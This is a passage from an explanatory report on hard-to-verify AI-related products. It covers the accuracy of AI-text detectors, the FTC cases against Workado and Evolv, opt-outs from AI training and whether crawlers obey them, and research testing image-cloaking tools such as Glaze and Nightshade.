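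The choice of human texts accounts for some of the disagreement. Researchers usually use texts written before ChatGPT's release. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 such texts from a public test collection, and Pangram and GPTZero classified all of them and all the AI texts correctly. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no false positives among 306 abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015. But Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9 percent.

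Some of these flags may be correct, because some authors probably used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6 percent of the recent theology abstracts but only 2.1 percent of the recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues found that texts with many long, academic words tended to score higher, but formal style can't be the whole explanation, since neither product flagged any of the older theology abstracts. The scores can't show whether theologians now use AI more than chemists do or their style has changed in a way that the detectors mistake for AI writing.

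Editing matters even more. Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the prose of each abstract, and Pangram then flagged 80.1 percent of the recent ones. A school that bans AI would count those flags as correct, while one that allows AI polishing would count them as false accusations. Karr and colleagues calculate the results both ways from the same scores.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) looked at the same problem in peer reviews, which are researchers' assessments of one another's papers. Pangram labelled 74.7 percent of AI-polished human reviews as simply human, while GPTZero did so for only 10.5 percent. So Pangram was stricter with abstracts but GPTZero was stricter with reviews. Karr and colleagues counted flags using a cut-off score of 0.5, while the study of reviews counted a "mixed" label as a flag. The texts and the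 polishing also differed. A buyer who had read only one of the studies would get the wrong idea about which product is stricter.

| Texts | Source | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human texts from before 2022 | *Synthetic Sources?* | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | Karr and colleagues | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 336 abstracts, 2023–25, AI use unknown | Karr and colleagues | 14.9 percent | 8.9 percent |
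| The same 336 after AI polishing | Karr and colleagues | 80.1 percent | 48.5 percent |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the same papers | Karr and colleagues | 97.3 percent | 85.1 percent |
| All the AI versions after a humanizer reworked them | Karr and colleagues | 3.4 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Human peer reviews after AI polishing | *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* | 25.3 percent | 89.5 percent |

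The humanizer in this table was Undetectable AI. Its success differs from what Jabarian and Imas found with StealthGPT a year earlier, but the studies used different humanizers and different kinds of text, so both results can be true. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense, which would matter to someone trying to cheat. Still, in this test, a student who openly had AI polish her own work would have been far more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write everything and then paid for a humanizer.

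Detectors also disagree on ordinary published text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labeled human and 500 it had labeled AI. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the "human" articles but only 392 of the "AI" ones. The other 108 "AI" articles could be human writing that Pangram mislabeled or AI writing that GPTZero missed, and counting agreements can't show which.

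New AI models make old test results unreliable. The University of Kentucky warns its teachers that detectors' performance shifts as AI models appear and change, often in much less than a semester. Accuracy can also depend heavily on which model was used. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that the detector Originality was 96 percent accurate on Arabic articles but wrongly flagged 8 percent of the human-written ones as AI. At the lightest of four levels of AI polishing, Originality's accuracy was 90 percent on articles polished by Claude Sonnet 4 and 23 percent on those polished by GPT-4o.

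Some universities have decided that AI detectors aren't worth using. *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) reports that a university committee found too little value in detectors to justify adopting them or using their results as evidence of misconduct. Karr and colleagues would allow a flag as weak evidence, considered alongside drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation of the work.

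### Fakes that people actually share

For pictures, video and sound, accuracy drops more steeply between test collections and real life. When Chandra and colleagues tested commercial products on material already in circulation, none reached 90 percent accuracy. Circulating files have usually passed through several apps that compress and crop them, which can destroy the traces a detector looks for. Each new generator also leaves different traces.

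A detector's usefulness also depends on who uses it, because some users check far more fakes than others. Suppose a detector did reach 90 percent accuracy on both real and fake clips. A fact-checker who receives 1,000 doubtful clips, half of them fake, would get 450 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. A platform that scans 1,000 ordinary uploads, 10 of them fake, would get 9 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. The detector would help the fact-checker, but it would be a nuisance to the platform because most of its flags would be wrong.

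### Two claims that regulators contested

Workado advertised 98.3 percent accuracy, but the model behind its detector reached 74.5 percent at best in the non-academic test, where it caught 53.2 percent of AI text. If half of the texts in that test were human and both figures come from the same run, the model wrongly flagged about 4 percent of human writing, and nearly all of its errors were AI texts it missed. In the imaginary school, it would catch about 53 of the 100 AI essays and flag about 38 honest ones, so roughly four in ten flags would be wrong.

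Exhibits in the FTC's complaint show that Workado advertised false positives as a strength. The company claimed on its website that the detector was so good that it would flag even human writing if it sounded robotic, and it offered customers a paraphrasing tool to fix the problem. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the settlement requires honest wording, and Workado must also describe its evidence for any claim about a text, image or video detector on the product's web page within a day of making the claim. Buyers can therefore at least see what kind of writing the company tested.

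The second case involved Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through scanners that use AI to find weapons. More than 800 American schools had them when the FTC took action in November 2024. The agency alleged that Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, according to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. A scanner's sensitivity setting works like a text detector's threshold. Evolv could truthfully have promised few missed weapons or few false alarms, but not both at the settings schools used.

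Evolv also had a report from an outside tester, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv described as fully independent. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes two versions of the results. Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanners did fairly well. A 52-page version, released by mistake, showed that the scanners detected just 58 percent of knives and missed two very small handguns.

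Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It told NBC Chicago that the FTC had challenged old marketing materials, not the core effectiveness of its products. No court ruled on the allegations, and the order does deal mainly with what Evolv may claim. But it also required the company to let some schools cancel their contracts, so the FTC evidently thought the claims had influenced what schools bought.

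New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in 2024. The police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the police's false positive rate as 4.29 percent. But if each of the 12 knives set off an alarm, 91 percent of the 130 alarms were false, because very few riders carried a weapon. The police published no estimate of how many weapons the scanners missed.

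## Opt-outs from AI training

An illustrator who opts out of AI training usually gets no feedback, whereas a teacher who runs an essay through an AI detector at least gets a verdict, even if it is wrong. This makes opt-outs among the hardest credence goods to judge.

### Four ways to opt out

To opt out, website owners mostly use robots.txt, a type of text file that dates from 1994 and sits at a standard address on a site. It lists the pages that crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, should leave alone. Crawlers have names, so an owner can refuse only OpenAI's collection of training data by naming GPTBot.

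Newer signals concern how a company uses a page after copying it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025. An owner can add the line "ai-train=no" to robots.txt to refuse training while still allowing search engines. Few sites use other signals. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found the "noai" tag, which the art site DeviantArt proposed, on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

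Do-not-train settings are switches inside a product, such as a chatbot or an image-hosting site. They cover what the customer gives that company and have no effect on copies other companies already hold.

A person can use an objection form to ask a company to leave her personal data or work out of AI training. The company then has to identify which data are hers, which is hard if, for example, a friend posted a photo of her.

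A registry is a shared list of works whose owners refuse to let AI train on them, and it helps only if developers check it. The company Spawning designed a file called ai.txt that developers are also supposed to check, each time they download a picture. This lets owners change their minds even after the picture's address has been added to a dataset.

| Opt-out | Who has to act | Does the law compel them? | What the user sees afterwards |
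|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and newer signals | The site owner or web host, then every company that runs a crawler | In the EU, makers of general-purpose AI models must respect valid signals; elsewhere it is mostly voluntary | Her own file, and crawler visits if she can read the server's log |
| Do-not-train setting | The account holder, then the company | Mainly through the company's own terms and privacy law | A switch in a new position |
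| Objection form | The person, then the company's staff | EU data protection law gives a right to object to some uses of personal data, with exceptions | At most a reply |
| Registry | The owner of the work, then every developer | Not by itself | Her entry in the list |

The EU's copyright rules let anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightholder has reserved that use. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations. But according to *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), no common standard settles which signals count as a valid reservation. A Budapest appeal court accepted robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid, as a valid objection in a case about a search engine. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient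 because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

Germany's highest civil court may say more about opt-outs on 17 December, when it is due to rule on a photographer's lawsuit against the non-profit behind a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned pictures, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The lower courts discussed whether a refusal in ordinary words on a website is machine-readable. In other countries, an opt-out may have no legal force. Liu and colleagues point to exceptions in Japanese and Singaporean copyright law that favour AI developers.

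### Requests and barriers

A line in robots.txt works like a "no junk mail" sticker, because the person delivering the leaflets decides whether to obey it. One artist surveyed by Liu and colleagues doubted that companies undeterred by copyright would heed "a polite notice on a website".

With active blocking, the web server refuses to send the page to a visitor it recognises as an AI crawler, or first sets a puzzle that is hard for programs to solve. Liu and colleagues estimated that at least 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites were blocking two of Anthropic's crawlers in this way in October 2024. Only 2 percent of those sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt.

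A barrier against AI crawlers fails if the site doesn't recognise them. Crawlers identify themselves with a line of text, which their operators can set to anything. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own websites in autumn 2026 and asked AI services questions about the pages. The program that fetched pages for xAI, the maker of Grok, sent requests from more than a thousand networks and identified itself as an ordinary web browser, so a site that blocked AI crawlers by name would have let it in.

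Site owners may also not know which crawlers they are blocking. Cloudflare offers a one-click feature that blocks AI crawlers but didn't publish the list of crawlers it covered, so Liu and colleagues sent requests to their own test site under hundreds of crawler names. The feature blocked 17 of the AI crawlers.

Even a tool that blocks crawlers perfectly is of little use against Google, which uses the same crawler to collect pages for its search engine and for AI. A site that blocks it will disappear from Google's search results. The owner can instead refuse "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, which asks Google not to train on the pages it copies. Google-Extended is not a separate crawler, so the owner can't tell from the server's log whether Google honours the request.

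### Who makes the request

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists recruited through professional networks. More than 97 percent wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who knew about the file and had a personal website, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how. The sample probably overrepresents artists who worry about AI, since 83 percent had already done something to protect their work, usually with the image cloak Glaze, so artists in general may know even less about robots.txt.

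Even artists who know about robots.txt often can't edit it. The researchers also looked at 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three-quarters used one of eight hosting companies. Only one of the eight, Wix, let customers edit robots.txt, and only if they paid. None of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a switch, which 17 percent of its artists had turned on. Squarespace promised them that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the switch only added requests to robots.txt, and the company had no way of knowing whether AI companies would comply.

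In some countries, the makers of web platforms make most of the requests to opt out of AI training. Lawenda examined 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026 and found that between 0.70 percent (Germany) and 3.82 percent (the Czech Republic) opted out. On platforms that opted their customers out by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites carried the opt-out signal, compared with at most 2.1 percent on platforms where customers had to turn it on themselves.

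The online-shop platform Shoptet alone accounted for 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs. Its "ai-train=no" line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, apparently through one software update. Nobody has asked the shopkeepers whether they know about it. For policymakers who want opt-outs to be common, platform defaults matter far more than publicity campaigns, but the law is unclear on whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision.

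### Do crawlers comply?

Researchers can test whether AI crawlers obey opt-outs, because a crawler has to visit a site to copy it and the visit leaves a record. Liu and colleagues set up two websites that banned AI crawlers in their robots.txt files and monitored them from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited on their own, and seven obeyed the ban. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and copied the pages anyway, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

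In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues studied crawlers on a university's websites. On one busy site, they replaced robots.txt every two weeks with a stricter version. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the next allowed most of them into only one folder, and the last banned most of them from the site. A banned crawler should request only robots.txt, so they scored each one by the share of its requests that went to that file.

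| Crawler | Main purpose | Liu and colleagues, 2024–25 | Kim and colleagues, 2025: score under a total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training data | Complied | 100 percent |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training data | Complied | 100 percent |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training data | Did not comply | 3 percent |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | AI search | Complied | 100 percent |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | Complied | 4 percent |
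| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | Not tested | 20 percent |

The results agree except on Applebot. The two tests differed in that the university's file still allowed Googlebot and seven other crawlers, and it had changed only recently. Some crawlers rarely recheck the file, so they may keep following an old version.

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter, which was true on average but not of the crawlers that collect training data. Those crawlers' overall compliance rate was 56 percent when asked to slow down, 35 percent when limited to one folder and 77 percent when banned from the whole site. GPTBot kept to the permitted folder in 31 percent of its requests, but stayed out completely when banned. An owner who wants to keep training crawlers away from part of a site may therefore do better to ban them from all of it, although this evidence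 comes from one site.

Both studies could score only crawlers that gave a name, and a company that wants to ignore an opt-out has good reason not to name its crawler. Browsers running without a screen, which are often anonymous crawlers, scored 1 percent under the total ban.

Companies also change their practices. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT fetch pages from their sites, and its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and complied. In autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues never saw ChatGPT-User request the file, while Anthropic's equivalent almost always did. Their file allowed every crawler, so no crawler could break its rules, but a program that never reads the file is unlikely to follow it. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asks for each page.

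A site owner's ban on GPTBot alone doesn't cover ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer questions and doesn't collect training data. But Liu and colleagues point out that a fetched page can become part of a conversation, and some companies train on conversations, so the page may still be used for training.

### Material collected before the opt-out

An opt-out in robots.txt applies only to later visits. Suppose a crawler copied an illustrator's site in 2022 for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. If she bans every AI crawler in 2026, a developer can still download the 2022 copy without visiting her site. The ban also won't affect copies that fans have posted elsewhere or a model that has already trained on her pictures.

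In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a similar delay in chatbots that look things up on the web. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visiting crawler a version with its own random details. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later repeated "Los Angeles", the researchers could tell which crawler had supplied the page.

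After two months, the researchers took ten of the sites offline and banned all crawlers from the other ten through robots.txt. Of the eighteen chatbots that had repeated details from the sites, twelve still did so for both groups over the next two weeks, and only Duck.ai stopped for both. Many were using copies that search engines had made earlier, so they hadn't necessarily broken a rule, and those copies may expire after the two weeks tested. If an owner asks a chatbot about her site the week after opting out, she may well get an answer, but this won't tell her whether anyone has ignored her request.

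### Looking for traces in the finished model

If the illustrator can't see the training data, she might hope to find her work by testing the model itself, a method researchers call membership inference. A model often responds differently to examples it trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise this difference and guess whether a given record had been in the training data. A tester could check whether a language model predicts the text of the illustrator's blog post unusually well.

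Membership inference tests try to detect whether a model trained on a particular work, but Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that they often flag examples that merely resemble something in the training data. A test might therefore flag a photographer's picture of a famous bridge when the model had trained only on other people's photographs of it. Rezaei and Liu imagine an investigator presenting such a test to a judge, and the company discrediting it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar examples.

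*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes the more basic objection that outsiders can't measure the false positive rate. Testers of AI detectors can use essays written before ChatGPT, which they know people wrote. To find out how often membership inference wrongly indicates that a model was trained on the illustrator's work, testers would need the same model trained without that work. Outsiders can't build one, because they don't know what else was in the training data and couldn't afford to repeat the training. A positive result may still be grounds for suspicion.

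Planted text avoids the problem, because the person who plants it can calculate the odds of a coincidence. Suppose the illustrator invents 1,000 names for a shade of blue, draws one at random and publishes only that one, in a sentence on her blog. Later, someone with the right access checks which of the 1,000 names the model assigns the highest probability in that sentence. If the model never trained on the blog or a copy of it, the published name has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. With separate draws on two pages, the chance that both names come first by coincidence is one in a million.

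Zhang and colleagues consider tests on such specially planted data sound, along with tests on watermarked training data and cases where somebody gets a model to reproduce the data itself. But planted text is only a partial check:

- A model can train on a page without remembering a phrase that appeared there once, so finding no trace proves little.
- The illustrator has to plant the text before the crawler comes. She can't test for pictures that companies have already collected.
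- The test needs the model's probabilities for particular words, which many chatbots don't show.
- A chatbot that can search the web may simply read the name on her blog, as the chatbots did in the experiment by Seiden and colleagues.
- A match shows that her text got into the training data, but not when or how. The company may have used a copy from before she opted out.

### Do Not Track and the data-removal services

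Web browsers began offering a similar opt-out, called Do Not Track, around 2011. When a user switched it on, the browser sent a signal with every request asking websites not to track the user from site to site. The user could see that the box was ticked, but most websites ignored the signal, and no general law in the United States required them to act on it. When Microsoft decided in 2012 to turn Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer, advertising groups argued that the signal no longer expressed the user's choice. The group drafting the standard closed in 2019.

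Lawenda cites research that found the effect of opt-out signals depends on whether recipients accept them as the user's choice. AI companies could object that Shoptet's default doesn't reflect the user's choice, as advertisers did with Microsoft's, although EU law gives AI companies a duty that American advertisers didn't have. Privacy laws such as California's back Global Privacy Control, a later browser signal.

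The second precedent is a paid service that removes people's profiles from people-search sites, which publish details such as addresses and phone numbers. A customer could check the result only by searching for herself on each site, and again months later. In 2024 Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* did this for 32 volunteers, with seven removal services and 13 people-search sites. The researchers recorded 332 listings for the 28 volunteers they then signed up for services, according to an excerpt in Schneier on Security's *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective* (2024). They checked again after a week, a month and four months, and each time every volunteer still had information on some of the sites.

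Slashdot's *Paying To Be Removed From People-Search is 'Largely Ineffective,' Says Study* (2024) reported that paid removal services removed 35 percent of profiles from people-search sites over four months, while opting out by hand removed 70 percent within a week. Price was a poor guide to quality. EasyOptOuts, the cheapest service at $19.99 a year, was one of the two best performers, according to The Record, while others cost up to $249.

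The comparison with opting out by hand is shaky, because only four volunteers were outside the paid group. If they had as many listings as the others, about 12 each, the 70 percent figure is based on fewer than 50 profiles. Consumer Reports did not consider the results statistically significant. Even Optery, which came first, called the study poorly designed and its conclusions misleading. Still, the researchers could check whether a profile had been removed by looking for it on the people-search site, and anyone who doubted a vendor's claim could do the same.

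## Tools that alter images to stop AI from learning from them

An illustrator who doesn't trust AI companies to honour an opt-out can alter her pictures before she posts them. The best-known tools for this are Glaze and Nightshade, which Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago offers for free. When the group released Nightshade in January 2024, it called opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable" (MediaNama, 2024).

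### What each tool promises

Glaze, released in March 2023, is meant to stop people from using AI to copy an individual artist's style. A copyist can fine-tune an existing image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, by training it a little further on the artist's work, and then ask it for any subject in that style. According to the paper *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card can be enough for the fine-tuning.

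Image generators convert each picture into a long list of numbers that represents its subject, colours and style. The part that does this is the feature extractor. Glaze looks for a change that a person will barely notice but that greatly alters the numbers for style:

1. It picks a style quite unlike the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's oil painting.
2. It uses an image generator to repaint her picture in that style, with the same subject and layout.
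3. It adjusts her original picture slightly, over and over, until the feature extractor gives it nearly the same numbers as the repainted copy.

Glaze starts with an artist's picture, *x*, and a copy repainted in another style, *x′*, such as Van Gogh's. It then searches for a change, δ, that brings the features extracted from the altered picture, Φ(*x* + δ), as close as possible to those extracted from the copy, Φ(*x′*), while keeping the visible difference below a limit, *p*. A generator that trains on the altered pictures learns a mixture of the two styles. A higher *p* gives more protection but makes the change more noticeable, especially in flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Of 1,156 people from the art community who saw samples, more than 92 percent said they would post the pictures altered with *p* at 0.05, the setting used in the main tests.

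Nightshade is aimed at companies that train new generators on pictures from the web. It changes a picture so that a model associates it with the wrong thing. For example, enough altered pictures of dogs could lead a generator to draw cats when asked for a dog. Earlier attacks of this kind required control of about 20 percent of the training data. But Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, found that even a model trained on billions of pictures has relatively few of any one subject in its training data, and that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt its response to a particular prompt.

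An illustrator who uses only Nightshade may be guarding against the wrong threat. Her altered pictures might help to spoil a company's next model if enough other artists do the same, but Nightshade wasn't designed to stop a hobbyist from fine-tuning a generator on her portfolio. Glaze was, but its makers warn that it does little to protect styles that generators can already imitate well, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime.

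### The makers' test and the outsiders' test

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze by fine-tuning image generators on the work of four living artists and many historical ones. They then showed other artists the imitations beside the originals and asked whether the protection had succeeded. With Glaze, 93.3 percent of ratings said it had, compared with 4.6 percent when the pictures had no protection. The figure stayed above 85 percent when the researchers tried to remove the protection, and was 87.2 percent when they had protected only a quarter of an artist's pictures. They also sent protected pictures to a commercial imitation service, which failed to copy the style according to more than 92 percent of ratings.

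Outsiders soon reported ways around Glaze. Spawning, the company behind ai.txt, wrote in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it had got past Glaze in under an hour, although Spawning was promoting a rival approach. In 2023 another research team published a removal method, IMPRESS. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that the method had little effect for artists who weren't already famous enough to be in the generator's training data.

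*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, June 2024) describes a stronger test of Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, using art by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each tool, the researchers tried plain fine-tuning and four ways of getting around the protection, which made 15 combinations. Paid raters then compared two imitations, one by a generator trained on protected pictures and one by a generator trained on the unprotected originals. Raters would almost never prefer the imitation based on protected pictures if the protection worked perfectly, and would choose it about half the time if the protection did nothing.

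The best of the four methods had a median above 40 percent for all three tools, so the cloaks still made a small difference. It worked about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5 percent) and historical ones (42.2 percent), so the objection to IMPRESS didn't apply. All the necessary software existed before the cloaks came out.

Glaze also did worse than expected when the researchers didn't try to get around it. Raters preferred the imitation made from cloaked pictures 30 percent of the time, whereas the makers' results implied at most 10 percent. The researchers attributed the gap to small differences between the fine-tuning program Glaze's makers used and the common one they used themselves, and an artist can't control which program a copyist uses.

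The raters were ordinary online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study that showed the tools' limits. Artists might have noticed stylistic flaws that the workers missed. But customers usually aren't artists either, and an illustrator loses a commission when a customer accepts an imitation.

### LightShed and ordinary image models

Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, use them to make thousands of before-and-after pairs, and train a program to spot the difference. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LightShed*. Their program detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade-altered pictures, wrongly flagged no unaltered ones, and removed the alterations well enough to make the pictures usable for training again. It also worked on Glaze, and a single model could recognise several tools' alterations.

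TU Darmstadt is one of the universities involved in LightShed. Its first public statement about the work, *Light in the darkness* (2025), said that the tools' protective effect "may have been overestimated". Three months later, in the university's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), the researchers wrote that the tools offer "only a false sense of protection". The earlier wording fits the evidence better. LightShed shows what a capable opponent can do, but its developers share the code only with researchers, so it doesn't show how many copyists can do the same.

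Someone copying protected images may not need a special program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …*, a study led from Virginia Tech, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary image-editing models on six protection schemes in eight case studies, without adapting the models to any scheme. The table gives the main results for each scheme.

| Scheme | Purpose | What the team measured | Before | After |
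|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | Stop style imitation | Imitations for which a classifier had Van Gogh among its top three guesses | 1.3 percent | 74.6 percent |
| UnGANable | Stop deepfake editing of faces | Reconstructed faces that matched the real person | 0 percent | 77.8 percent |
| SIREN | Show that a model trained on certain pictures | Generated pictures that the scheme could trace | 100 percent | 1.6 percent |
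| PRC | Watermark AI pictures | Watermarks detected | 100 percent | 25.8 percent |
| Tree-Ring | Watermark AI pictures | Watermarks detected | 100 percent | 68.1 percent |
| VINE | Watermark existing pictures | Watermarks detected | 100 percent | 87.8 percent |

VINE held up best, but a much simpler change to the picture cut its detection rate to 6.6 percent. The team also rebuilt UnGANable to account for the editing model. In a test of the rebuilt version on 17 pictures, only 17 percent survived.

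The study didn't include Glaze or Nightshade. Of the six tools, only Mist is meant to stop style imitation, and the evidence on it is thinner than the table suggests. The test used 19 Van Gogh pictures, and the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1 percent of the imitations after the editing. Generators also already know Van Gogh's style, which makes it easy to imitate.

In a second test of Mist, people compared generated pictures of cats. More than 85 percent of the time, they preferred pictures generated from unprotected originals to pictures generated from images that LightShed had cleaned, so LightShed did badly against a tool it was supposed to defeat. But they showed no clear preference between pictures generated from unprotected originals and those generated from Mist-protected ones, so Mist may have had little effect in that test. Like the makers' figures for Glaze, the figures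 for removal tools can change a good deal when somebody else runs the test.

### The one-shot problem

An artist can cloak a picture only before publishing it. A copyist who downloads it can keep the file until someone finds a way to remove the cloak, and updating the tool won't change that copy. Two of Hönig's co-authors made the same point in 2021 about cloaks against facial recognition. A picture published today must therefore withstand every removal method that anyone invents later.

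A test at release can't show how long a cloak will keep working. If a cloak defeats every known method at first, but there is a 20 percent chance each year that somebody finds a way around it, the chance that it still works after five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The 20 percent is invented, but Glaze's first version lasted about 15 months before Hönig and colleagues published their attack, and they found that the later version 2.0 was also vulnerable.

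The study by Pleimling and colleagues shows how an unchanged protection can weaken as other people's software improves. The PRC watermark was still detectable in 87.8 percent of pictures edited with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, but in only 25.8 percent of those edited with the newer model FLUX.

Temporary protection can still be useful. In the Glaze survey, more than 81 percent of artists said that their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about theft of their old styles. For an illustrator like that, a tool that works for two years might protect the pictures she cares most about protecting. Temporary protection is less useful to someone whose style hasn't changed in 20 years, and least useful to someone who cloaks photographs of her face.

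### A deterrent or a false assurance?

Glaze's makers have warned that its protection may not last. They wrote in their 2023 paper that they were "under no illusion" that it would remain future-proof, and they describe it on their website as "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry". In a reply to Hönig and colleagues on the same site, they agreed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but said that it often damaged the picture, especially faces and textured art. They released version 2.1 in response.

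Their main disagreement was about whether imperfect protection is worth having. They wrote that "security is an ongoing battle" and compared Glaze to antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though they can't guarantee future protection. They expected artists to "re-glaze their images as needed".

An antivirus update protects the whole computer from then on, including old files, but a Glaze update protects only the pictures that an artist cloaks afterwards, not the copies that people already have. If she re-cloaks the pictures on her website, later copyists will find it harder to imitate her style, unless they find the old versions in a web archive.

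Nightshade's makers claim even less for it. They say it is meant "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that companies have a reason to pay for the data. Zhao compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The same article quotes a prediction that companies would find the damage "incredibly difficult" to fix because they would have to identify and remove each altered picture, but LightShed does this automatically.

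Whether Nightshade still deters anyone depends on what a company does after detecting it. If the company throws the picture out, the artist gets what she wanted, and Nightshade works as an opt-out that the company has a selfish reason to respect. If the company cleans the picture and trains on it, Nightshade only adds a cost. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per picture, cleaning 5.85 billion pictures would cost $5.85 million, while licensing them at just 10 cents each would cost $585 million. To judge whether Nightshade deters companies, someone would need to know the real cost of cleaning and what companies do with the pictures they flag, and only the companies know what they do with them.

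How well Glaze works depends on how many copyists give up. Hönig and colleagues showed that people with little skill could get around it, but not that most would. Researchers could find out by giving 200 hobbyists a day to imitate an unfamiliar artist, half from cloaked pictures and half from uncloaked ones. If 90 people in the uncloaked group and 30 in the cloaked group produced something a client would accept, Glaze would be a good deterrent, even though experts can defeat it. If 85 in the cloaked group succeeded, it wouldn't be. The closest evidence so far is the makers' 2023 test on the commercial imitation service, which made no known effort to remove the cloak.

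The answer also depends on what the artist would have done without the tool. In the Glaze survey, 53 percent of the artists who posted their work online expected to post less or take work down because of AI, and more than half of that group thought doing so would seriously harm their careers. Hönig and colleagues worry that a broken tool could persuade such artists it is safe to keep posting.

Artists who rely on Glaze in this way need to know how long the protection is likely to last. The makers say they repeated the warning on the website, on the download page, on Twitter and in emails, and the games site Kotaku quoted it when Glaze came out. But the website's list of known attacks stops at the one from June 2024 and leaves out LightShed. The makers also write there that several everyday changes to a picture don't break Glaze, although Hönig and colleagues found that one of them significantly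 weakened the version they tested. In November 2026 the Glaze home page offered version 2.2, whose advertised improvement was support for newer graphics cards.

By mid-2025 people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. That figure reflects demand for protection but doesn't measure what users thought they were getting, and an artist who installs every update is counted several times. A survey could ask users whether an update would protect pictures they had already posted if somebody found a way to remove Glaze next year. If most said yes, the makers' repeated warnings would have failed.

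### What an artist can check at home

An illustrator can see how much a cloaking tool changes her picture by comparing the two versions side by side at full size. She can check whether uncloaked copies of her work are still online, because someone copying her style will prefer those. She can also ask an image generator for a picture in her style, using her name. If the result is good, the generator can already imitate her, and cloaking new pictures won't undo that. A poor result or a refusal is weaker evidence that it can't, because OpenAI, for example, blocks some requests for the styles of living artists.

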